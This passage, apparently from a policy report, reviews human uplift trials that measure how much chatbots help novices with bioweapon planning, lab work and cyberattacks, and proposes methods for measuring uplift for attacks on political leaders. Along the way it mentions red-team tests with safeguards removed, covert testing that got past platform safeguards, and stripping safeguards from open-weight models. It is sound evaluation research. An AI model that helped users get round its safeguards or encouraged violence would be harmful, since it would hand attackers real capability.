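The largest laboratory trial is a good illustration of the steps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe an experiment that Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.)

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they would be in.

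An independent statistician then used a computer program to randomly assign 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. If people had chosen their own groups, the most enthusiastic might have picked AI, and the researchers might have mistaken the effect of their enthusiasm for an effect of AI. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, more reliably in larger groups.

Both groups had the same tasks, the same equipment and the internet. The AI group could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without some of their usual safeguards. For the control group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. The baseline was therefore what a novice can do with a search engine.

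Participants handed in their work under code names, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before passing them to the assessors. The assessors did not know who had used AI, so their expectations could not influence the marks. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Finally, the researchers compared the groups. They had publicly registered their main measure of success before the trial began, so they could not try many measures afterwards and report the most striking one.

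### Absolute and relative uplift

Researchers can report uplift as a difference or a ratio, as in the soufflé example. *Absolute uplift* is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, and *relative uplift* is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 1% to 4% on one task and from 20% to 80% on another. Relative uplift is fourfold in both cases, but absolute uplift is 3 percentage points on the harder task and 60 on the easier one. Nearly everyone would still fail the harder task, while most people could now do the easier one.

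Relative uplift is still useful for judging what share of the present danger comes from AI. On both tasks, three out of four successes with AI would not have happened without it, assuming that AI made nobody perform worse. Absolute uplift is better for judging how much danger AI has added.

### Written plans and computer-based questions

Anthropic published one of the best-known uplift figures, 2.53, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. The card describes the model's abilities and risks and was released with it in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had either Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

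The average mark was 25% in the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Opus 4 gave an absolute uplift of 38 percentage points and a relative uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic calls this a controlled trial but does not mention random assignment. In groups this small, one or two unusually able people could noticeably change the average.

These percentages are marks, so a score of 63% does not mean that a plan has a 63% chance of working. Every participant made critical errors, including those with Opus 4. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) adds that participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these errors than the control group. That is a real improvement, since a plan with two fatal mistakes is easier to repair than one with six. But if Deloitte had passed only plans with no critical errors, every group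 would have scored zero and the trial would have found no uplift.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a larger uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had tried.

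Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so relative uplift as defined above was about 3.4, and absolute uplift was about 12 percentage points. The two ratios are close when success is rare but can differ greatly when it is common. In the invented example of a rise from 20% to 80%, relative uplift is 4 but the odds ratio is 16.

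The study is also smaller than its 57 participants suggest. Of these, 47 had scientific backgrounds and worked on the two longer sets of problems. The other ten, who had no scientific background, did the six question-and-answer sets, switching between having AI and not having it from one task to the next. This design is reasonable because comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but most of the evidence on those six sets still comes from how ten people happened to use a chatbot.

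The one set on which AI did not help was the one where participants in both groups received the published paper on which the problem was based. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the hard part, which was finding it. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate this result, but the explanation is plausible because a chatbot adds less for somebody who already has the right document.

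### The largest study of written plans

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights published a much larger study in July 2026. They compared a pre-release model with ordinary web search. They invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 "red teams", apparently one person each, wrote attack plans in one of the four CBRN fields.

In three of the fields, participants had to know a little of the relevant science but not much. Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners, whom they expected to be unable to act on a model's advice, and people with more training, who could plan an attack without a model. Participants in these fields played a lone attacker with $7,500, which is close to this report's definition of a low-resource attacker. In the nuclear field, they played a smuggler with ten times as much money.

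The study had three groups, or arms, with about 175 people in each:

- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another.
- The control-only group wrote a plan without the model and then stopped.
- The treatment-only group wrote a plan with the model from the start and then stopped.

This allowed Gupta and colleagues to separate two kinds of uplift. *Generative uplift* is the help a model gives someone writing a plan from nothing. They measured it by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. *Revisionist uplift* is the help a model gives someone who already has a plan. They measured it by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones. Jaswant Singh Chail, for example, already had a target and a weapon when he started using a chatbot, so any help with planning would have been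 revisionist.

Some of the apparent revisionist uplift may have come from extra time. The crossover group had six hours on the first day and four more on the second, and no group revised its plans without the model. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem.

Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Facilitators had removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". At least two technical experts judged the science in each plan, and at least two operational experts judged questions such as whether police would stop the attacker.

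Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" if at least one of their measures met two conditions for both generative and revisionist uplift. The difference had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures, and it had to be at least 10% of the measure's full range.

The model exceeded the limits only in the radiological field. The biological and nuclear fields showed no material uplift. In the chemical field, the model seemed to help people revise the operational parts of their plans but did not improve the science, and it did not exceed the limits overall. In at least one field, the generative and revisionist results were both statistically significant but pointed in opposite directions, so a study that measured only one would have been misleading. After the developers added safeguards, they repeated the test and the model no longer exceeded the limits.

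This study is the best available evidence that a chatbot's answers are a poor measure of uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field, and all four fields passed the study's threshold. A compliance test would have flagged all four fields on the basis of those answers, but comparison with people who had only web search confirmed material uplift in one.

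A model found to give "no material uplift" may still have given some. The 10% rule tests absolute uplift, so raising a plan's estimated chance of success from 2% to 8% would not have counted, even though the chance quadrupled. A model that helped people only when they started from nothing would also have failed the test. But a field could pass on a single measure at a single stage of the plan, so passing does not mean that the whole plan became much more likely to work.

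Gupta and colleagues classify their study as a randomised controlled trial, but they describe balancing the groups by experience with AI and do not mention random assignment. This leaves more room for hidden differences between the groups. Nobody carried out the plans, so the likelihoods of success are expert opinions. Experts can be badly wrong about what novices will achieve, as the Active Site trial showed.

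### Trials in the laboratory

Two small pilots came before the Active Site trial. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people try basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and found no sign of uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to help and suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people had assumed.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the second pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory tried a harmless three-day procedure as a proxy task. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT's o1 model. One person in the internet-only group and three in the AI group finished on the first attempt.

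The relative uplift of 3 is large, but it could be due to chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were always going to succeed, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. The gap also narrowed after a second attempt, when the AI group had four successes and the control group had three, although the paper describes only one extra success in the control group, which would make two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what people could do entirely alone.

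The researchers also saw AI hold people back. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

The Active Site trial was far bigger. Its participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, and the main measure was whether they completed the three most important ones. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Absolute uplift was −1.4 percentage points and relative uplift was 0.79.

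Hardly anybody had expected this result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

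So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for relative uplift runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. On one of the three main tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this is weaker evidence because dropping the others partly undoes the random assignment. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and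 the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, modest uplift seems a better reading of the whole trial than no uplift.

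### Is the gap between written and physical work real?

The table compares the four trials that give simple figures for both groups. Gains look larger on written and computer-based work than in the laboratory, except in the very small Los Alamos pilot.

| Trial | What the figures count | Without AI | With AI | Absolute uplift (points) | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Marks for a written plan | 25% | 63% | 38 | 2.5 |
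| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems | About 5% | About 17% | 12 | 3.4 |
| Los Alamos, first attempt | People who finished a laboratory procedure | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 | 3 |
| Hong and colleagues | People who finished three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The gap probably exists because laboratory work depends more on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. In the Active Site trial, participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work.

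But some of the gap may come from differences in scoring. Anthropic's trial gave partial credit, while Active Site scored its main result as all or nothing. If the trials had swapped methods, Anthropic's would have shown no uplift, because every written plan had critical errors, and Active Site's laboratory trial would have shown some, because the AI group got further.

Uplift is also hard to detect in tasks with many steps, even when AI helps with every step. Suppose a task has five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each one from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 8% (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 and 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). In a trial with 76 people in each group, about two would succeed without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

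A trial on cyberattacks helps to separate these explanations because it involved no physical work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 participants. The trial used three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Almost nobody could finish the harder attacks with or without AI, and the estimates of uplift for whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

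AI did not help much more in a trial that took place entirely on computers, so physical skill is probably not the main obstacle. The length of the task seems to matter at least as much. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They suggest that AI gave novices basic skills, motivation to carry on, or both. On the easiest attack, novices' completion rate rose by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for participants with a technical background.

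There is also evidence that AI helps with laboratory work more than the Active Site trial found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports two findings from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol as those with only the internet, and in the institute's internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding still concerns a written product. The second challenges the pattern more, but its importance depends on how well novices would have done without AI, and those in Anthropic's 2024 pilot did well without it.

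### Small samples, older models and inexperienced users

Small samples could explain much of the disagreement between the trials. Anthropic's groups had 8 to 10 people, the groups at Los Alamos had five, and even the Active Site trial's main result rests on nine successes. Trials this small will sometimes find large effects that don't exist and miss real ones. The exact figures are therefore less trustworthy than the general pattern, which also appears in the step-by-step results from larger trials.

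The age of the models tested matters more, because the companies have since replaced all of them with much more capable ones. Gupta and colleagues summarize a RAND study of models from the summer of 2023, which found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans, and an OpenAI study from 2024, which found at most a mild one. In Anthropic's trials of written plans, relative uplift was 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

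Newer models might help in the laboratory too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports on an analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, of the Active Site participants' conversations with chatbots. The chatbots often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift, although better advice would not remove every other obstacle.

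SecureBio has an even stronger objection to relying on tacit knowledge for protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, a trial built around a difficult procedure could make novices look less dangerous than they are. The same applies outside biology, because attackers can choose an easier method, while trial participants must do the assigned task.

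After learning the Active Site results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only modest progress. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in a repeat in 2030. They had just learned that their earlier forecasts were too high, so they may have overcorrected.

Participants' lack of practice with AI is another possible explanation. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a chatbot, although a picture might have helped the chatbot work out what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were evidently not using the tools as well as they could. One of the Active Site researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that many participants may be slow to learn how to use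 AI well, and that other people may take months to build useful tools around a new model. Trials could therefore underestimate what a practised user would achieve.

There is some evidence against this explanation. On the one task for which Hong and colleagues could check, participants who used the chatbots most did no better than those who used them least. This comparison was not randomised, though, so the heaviest users may have asked for more help because they were struggling.

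Practice would also have to teach users when to disbelieve a chatbot, because somebody planning an attack usually has no examiner to correct their mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control group. AI therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers, but that judgement was still poor.

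### What carries over to attacks on leaders

The closest match is between the trials of written plans and the research and planning stages of an attack. AI has clearly improved novices' performance on this kind of work. The onboarding effect may also carry over, if easier first steps keep people from giving up.

The size of the uplift in these trials does not carry over to attacks on political leaders, because the researchers mostly chose tasks where a lack of expert knowledge is a major obstacle and AI could help a lot. An attack on a leader may need much less knowledge. Most attackers have used conventional weapons, and Tetsuya Yamagami made the gun he used to kill Shinzo Abe before ChatGPT existed. Where knowledge was never the main obstacle, AI could produce impressive written plans while hardly changing what the attacker can do.

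The trials also left out the people whose job is to stop an attack. A laboratory procedure can fail for many reasons, but bodyguards and police actively look for threats and change their arrangements when they find one. Operational experts did estimate whether security forces would interrupt each stage of a written plan, which is the closest any of these studies came to including an opponent. However, the plans were for attacks on public events rather than on a guarded person, and nobody was reacting to what the participants did.

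The trials also didn't require secrecy. Participants could work openly in a supervised room, and the laboratory trials supplied the equipment and materials. A real attacker has to obtain these without arousing suspicion and hide the plan from family and friends, perhaps for months. In some of the trials, the researchers switched off safeguards that might have blocked a request or reported the user. With safeguards on, AI may help less. Half the AI users in the RAND cyber trial met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more further tries. But most AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little trouble with safeguards.

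Active Site's participants could also try each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks and learn from their failures. Someone with a 10% chance of success at each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). An attacker who reaches a guarded leader will rarely get a second attempt, so a success rate from a trial with unlimited attempts would be far too high an estimate of the attacker's chance of success.

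Other differences could make the trials underestimate the danger. Their participants were volunteers, often students, who had no wish to hurt anyone, and an obsessed attacker might persist for much longer. The trials also did not measure whether a chatbot could strengthen someone's resolve, as Chail's seems to have done.

Even within biology, the forecasters did not expect danger to rise in proportion to uplift. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it. Given this fivefold uplift, they put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7%, up from 0.3% in their original forecast. They evidently thought that causing an outbreak takes much besides laboratory skill, and such other obstacles may matter even more in an attack on a guarded leader.

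## How to measure what AI adds for this threat

No public trial has measured uplift for attacks on political leaders, so anyone who wants a figure has to design most of the study themselves. Three papers on method can help. In work led by RAND, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about what goes wrong in human uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a framework specifically for harmful tasks. None of the three covers political leaders, and two of them differ on how strong the evidence needs to be.

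### Choosing the control group

As in the soufflé example, the size of the uplift depends on what people have instead of the AI system. The practitioners described control groups that had basic internet search, other software, or access to human experts. Four options seem worth considering for this threat.

| What the control group has | What the comparison measures | Who would use the result |
|---|---|---|
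| No tools | What AI adds to a person's own knowledge | Hardly anyone, since most people have the internet |
| A search engine | What AI adds to older tools | Protection services and lawmakers |
| An older AI model | What a new model adds to its predecessor | Developers tracking their own progress |
| A current open-weight model | What a closed model adds to one that nobody can withdraw | A company deciding how to release a closed model |

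Suppose researchers gave a harmless planning task to these four groups and to a fifth group with a new closed model. In this invented example, the success rates are 10% with no tools, 30% with a search engine, 45% with the older model, 55% with the open-weight model and 60% with the new one. The new model's absolute uplift is then 50, 30, 15 or 5 percentage points, depending on which group is the control.

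Running five groups is expensive. If researchers can afford only two control groups, the best pair seems to be one group using a search engine and one using a current open-weight model, because they cover the two questions people most need answered.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a condition in which the AI system does the task alone. This matters more now that AI agents can complete long tasks by themselves. If the system alone succeeds 75% of the time and people using it succeed 60%, users are getting less out of it than they could, and uplift may grow as they learn. One practitioner complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. The AI-alone result gives a rough idea of how large that difference might be.

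### When the baseline moves

Many search results in 2026 come with an AI summary, unlike in 2022. A researcher who gives the control group "the internet" in each new trial will therefore measure less uplift over time, even if people with AI are doing better every year. To address this, Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control group, which belongs to one study, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing studies over time.

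A sensible approach is to use two baselines, one fixed and one updated over time. The fixed baseline could be a search engine without AI features, and the updated one the best alternative available at the time. An old open-weight model would also make a good fixed baseline, because researchers can keep an exact copy for years, which they can't do with a closed model. One practitioner described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, by which time the team had lost access to the earlier version.

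The updated comparison will often make a new closed model look harmless. Zhang notes, in the taxonomy of threat actors discussed earlier, that an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. The closed model therefore adds almost nothing beyond what people can already download, although both models may add a lot beyond a search engine.

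It is less reasonable to turn this comparison round and excuse an open-weight release because a closed model is just as good, since the release makes permanent the access that a company could otherwise have cut off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese AI developer Z.AI, argues that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a company can withdraw a closed model, suspend its users or report them to the police. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that nobody can effectively withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and rejects comparison with earlier open-weight releases as the test for a new one.

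Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be a hypothetical world, such as one in which the developer had offered the same model only through a restricted service. That is probably the most useful comparison for an open-weight release.

Researchers also have to decide which open-weight model a low-resource attacker could use. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. However, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves. The fairest baseline is therefore the best model, including modified versions, that an attacker with little money could realistically use. Using the top model on a leaderboard would overstate what the attacker already has and so underestimate the uplift.

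### Keeping the groups apart

People in the control group may secretly use AI, which would lower the measured uplift. One practitioner observed that people in a drug trial who aren't given the drug usually can't get it, but anyone can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control group's success rate rises to 30%, and the measured uplift falls from 40 percentage points to 30.

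Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops to prevent cheating. Others offer an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit to cheating without penalty. Dropping the people who confess could make the control group look more able than it was, because those who cheat may be the ones who found the task hardest. The guidelines recommend keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, and adjusting for actual AI use only as a secondary check.

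The groups should differ only in their access to AI. If the AI group also gets a better-designed website or extra training, researchers cannot tell whether the AI or the other advantages helped. Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, as they did in the Active Site trial, and those without one may get discouraged or try harder to prove a point. Researchers can check for this by recording how long people work.

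### Who should take part

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they have to study other people instead. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most uplift studies will use college students, who tend to be motivated and to know how to use AI. Like low-resource attackers, students have little money, but people who have attacked public figures vary widely in age, education and work history. A trial for this threat should therefore recruit well beyond universities.

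Evaluators should also analyse novices and experts separately. "Expert" here means someone with experience of the harmless task in the trial, not of violence. Suppose half the participants are novices, whose success rate rises from 10% to 30% with AI, and half are experts, who succeed 80% of the time either way. The combined rate rises from 45% to 55%, a ratio of only 1.2, although AI tripled the novices' success rate and did not change the experts' rate.

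To show that AI helps novices more than experts, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. Finding a statistically significant effect in one group and none in the other is not enough, because that pattern can easily arise by chance when the true effects are equal. According to the guidelines, testing the difference takes about four times as many people as testing the overall effect. Each subgroup contains half the participants, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

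Experience with AI is separate from experience with the task, since a professional organiser may never have used a chatbot and a teenager may use one all day. The guidelines recommend measuring both before assigning people to groups, and giving each group a similar mix. Some practitioners also train everyone to use AI before the trial. This makes the groups more comparable, but the result then applies to trained users, who may get more from AI than an untrained attacker would.

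### A harmless task

The task should be a proxy that teaches nobody anything about attacks, such as planning an event. Participants receive a brief for a food festival in an imaginary town, with a date, a small budget and a list of requirements. They have to find information, compare suppliers, and write a schedule and a budget. Halfway through, the organisers announce that the venue is no longer available, and everyone has to revise their plan. Graders then mark the plans against criteria written in advance.

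The exercise involves research, planning with little money and adapting to a setback, which are part of almost any project. It has no weapon, target or security arrangements. Researchers can also record who gives up and when. AI may affect persistence as well as ability, and a trial that left out the people who quit would miss the effect on persistence.

Results from a festival-planning task may not predict anything about planning violence. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity trial raised the same worry about tasks that seemed much closer to real attacks, asking who would care about uplift on an unrealistic task. Festival planners, like the participants in past trials, don't have to keep their plans secret or face anyone trying to stop them. A chatbot may also be unusually good at planning festivals because people have written so much about organising them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept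 that proxy tasks do not always predict real decisions, especially when people are working with AI.

They reply that researchers can test a proxy on other harmless tasks before relying on it. They suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and time, and using the scores to calculate how similar any two tasks are. Researchers then check whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. If uplift on the festival exercise doesn't predict uplift on planning a school trip, there is no reason to think it predicts anything about violence. The suggested standard is that the proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on new tasks.

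This is a good way to reject bad proxies, but it can't confirm that a proxy is good enough. The last step, from harmless tasks to a harmful one, stays untested, because testing it would mean running the experiment that the proxy was meant to avoid. The formula's results can also be falsely reassuring. In the paper's worked example, a proxy with a similarity score of 0.78 to the dangerous task gets an 88% chance of being valid, but a proxy with a similarity of zero would still get 68%. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the numbers only for illustration and say that real ones would have to come from data, which nobody has yet collected for attacks on leaders.

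A proxy is more reliable when researchers use it to compare AI models. If the festival exercise overstates uplift by a similar amount for every model, it will still rank them correctly. One practitioner also proposed asking domain experts, before a trial begins, how good the proxy is and what each possible result would mean. That would make it harder for anyone to dismiss the proxy later because they dislike the result.

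### How strong the evidence should be

The guidelines conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues' framework on statistics. The guidelines recommend a *p*-value below 0.005 before anyone announces a new effect of AI, on the grounds that false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. At that threshold, a result at least as extreme would occur less than once in 200 trials if AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual limit of 0.05 and are more worried about missing a real danger. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

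The stricter limit requires a larger trial. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 325 people in each group with the 0.05 limit and about 500 with the 0.005 limit. The median study the practitioners discussed had 110 participants in total.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. About 28 people in each group are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, but a trial of that size would fail to detect a doubling roughly four times out of five, and a doubling could matter a great deal. For the comparison with an open-weight model, detecting the 5-point difference in the invented example above, from 55% to 60%, would take about 2,500 people in each group.

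The limit for statistical significance should probably depend on how the result will be used. A company deciding whether to add a safeguard can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a researcher needs to announce that AI makes people more dangerous. In both cases, the range of plausible values is more informative than the label "significant" or "not significant". If a trial estimates that AI makes success 1.8 times as likely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 3.6, the result is not significant, but reporting it as "no uplift" would be badly misleading.

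Anyone who claims a model is safe should have to show that the whole interval lies below a limit chosen in advance. By that standard, the Active Site trial could rule out a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

### From a score to a chance of success

A trial measures performance on one task, while a real plan has several steps and usually fails if any step fails. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a plan into steps, estimates the chance of success at each and multiplies those chances together. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, developed the method for cyberattacks.

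If a plan has four independent steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or 6.25%. If AI raises the chance of success on one step to 0.8, the overall chance becomes 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.10, or 10%. The relative uplift for the whole plan is a factor of 1.6, and the absolute uplift is 3.75 percentage points, compared with 30 points for the step itself.

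The ratio for the plan is the same as the ratio for the step (0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6) regardless of the other steps, but the gain in percentage points depends heavily on them. If the other three steps each had a chance of 0.1, the overall chance would rise from 0.05% to 0.08%, a gain of only 0.03 points. A large gain on one step therefore adds little to the overall chance when the other steps remain very hard. AI also can't do much for a step that people nearly always manage without it. Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift on steps with a baseline above 85%, where even perfect help would multiply the overall chance by less than 1.2.

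Assuming that the steps are independent can understate the danger when planners differ in ability. Suppose half of them have a 0.9 chance of success at each of the four steps and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is still 0.5, so multiplying the averages again gives 6.25%. But the more capable half complete all four steps about 66% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true average is about 33%, roughly five times higher. It is easy to multiply averages by mistake when the figure for each step comes from a different trial with different people.

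The error can also go the other way, because getting through the early steps may attract attention that makes the later ones harder. Murray and colleagues deal with both problems by describing the type of attacker in advance and estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Multiplying these conditional estimates is valid, but a trial of a single task does not provide them.

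There may also be more than one way to complete a step. Suppose two routes have chances of success of 0.5 and 0.1, and AI raises the worse one to 0.5. A trial of that route alone would show a fivefold uplift, but someone who would have chosen the better route anyway gains nothing. A trial of one route can also miss uplift elsewhere. A practitioner warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

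### Attempts and detection

The chance of success applies only to people who make an attempt and aren't stopped beforehand. Murray and colleagues multiply it by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the harm each success causes, which for cyberattacks they measure in dollars. Second attempts on a guarded leader are rare, and it would be crude to put a price on the result, so a simpler formula will do for this threat:

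net change = change in attempts × change in the share undetected × change in the chance of success

Each term is the ratio of a value with AI to the same value without it. AI could raise or lower any of these values. The numbers in the table are all invented, including the ratio of 1.6, which comes from the four-step example.

| What AI does | Attempts | Share undetected | Chance of success | Net change |
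|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with planning only | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Also exposes more plans | 1 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Also makes plans harder to notice | 1 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Also encourages people to act | 1.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Also talks some people out of it | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

In the second row, AI makes each undetected attempt 60% more likely to succeed, but it also exposes so many plans that the overall danger stays the same. A human uplift trial would produce a result of 1.6 in every row, so any estimate of net uplift should also include detection. The analyst has to keep detection separate from the steps of the plan, because counting the chance of being stopped in both places would understate the danger.

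Trials cannot measure detection, so the evidence must come from companies and police. Useful figures would include how many users a company refers to the police, how many of those users turn out to have a serious plan, and how many known plotters used the company's chatbot without anyone noticing. The number of referrals alone would be misleading, since a company could raise it by reporting every angry remark.

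The estimate also has to be made separately for closed and open-weight models. Since developers cannot monitor downloaded copies of an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues suggest using patterns of abuse on comparable closed models as an indirect guide, but admit that this doesn't fully replace monitoring. A closed model and an open-weight one could therefore give the same uplift in a trial but affect the danger to leaders quite differently.

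Police and protection services can use AI too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that abilities that help attackers may also help defenders, but it finds little evidence so far on the effectiveness of measures to strengthen society's defences against AI risks. An estimate that assumes only attackers improve will be too high, but it would be just as arbitrary to assume that defenders will keep up.

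The effect on the number of attempts is the hardest to measure. No ethical experiment could test whether a chatbot encourages people to commit murder, and attacks are so rare that a count would reveal only a large change. Researchers can gather indirect evidence by measuring whether AI makes people persist with a harmless project, or whether a chatbot tends to agree with a simulated user who talks about violence. For now, any estimate of how much AI multiplies the number of attempts should give a range that includes 1, meaning no change.

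### With and without safeguards

Running a trial with safeguards switched off measures how much a model could help, and repeating it with safeguards on measures how much the model helps the people who actually use it. The difference is the effect of the safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate this difference before they build an open-weight model, because research suggests that it grows as models get larger. Once such a model is public, the result without safeguards is the safer guide because others may remove the safeguards.

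An exercise that uses harmless proxy tasks can only measure uplift without safeguards, even if the safeguards are all switched on, because no chatbot will refuse to help with a food festival. Researchers need a separate compliance test to learn what the safeguards do. The testers should be persistent, because GAO's covert tests eventually got past the safeguards of all four platforms.

Combining the two results into an average can obscure a large uplift for a few users. Suppose the proxy trial finds an uplift of 20 points, and the compliance test suggests that safeguards stop 90% of users. If the people who are stopped gain nothing, the average uplift is about 2 points. But the remaining 10% still get the full 20 points, and they are probably the most determined.

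### Expert judgement

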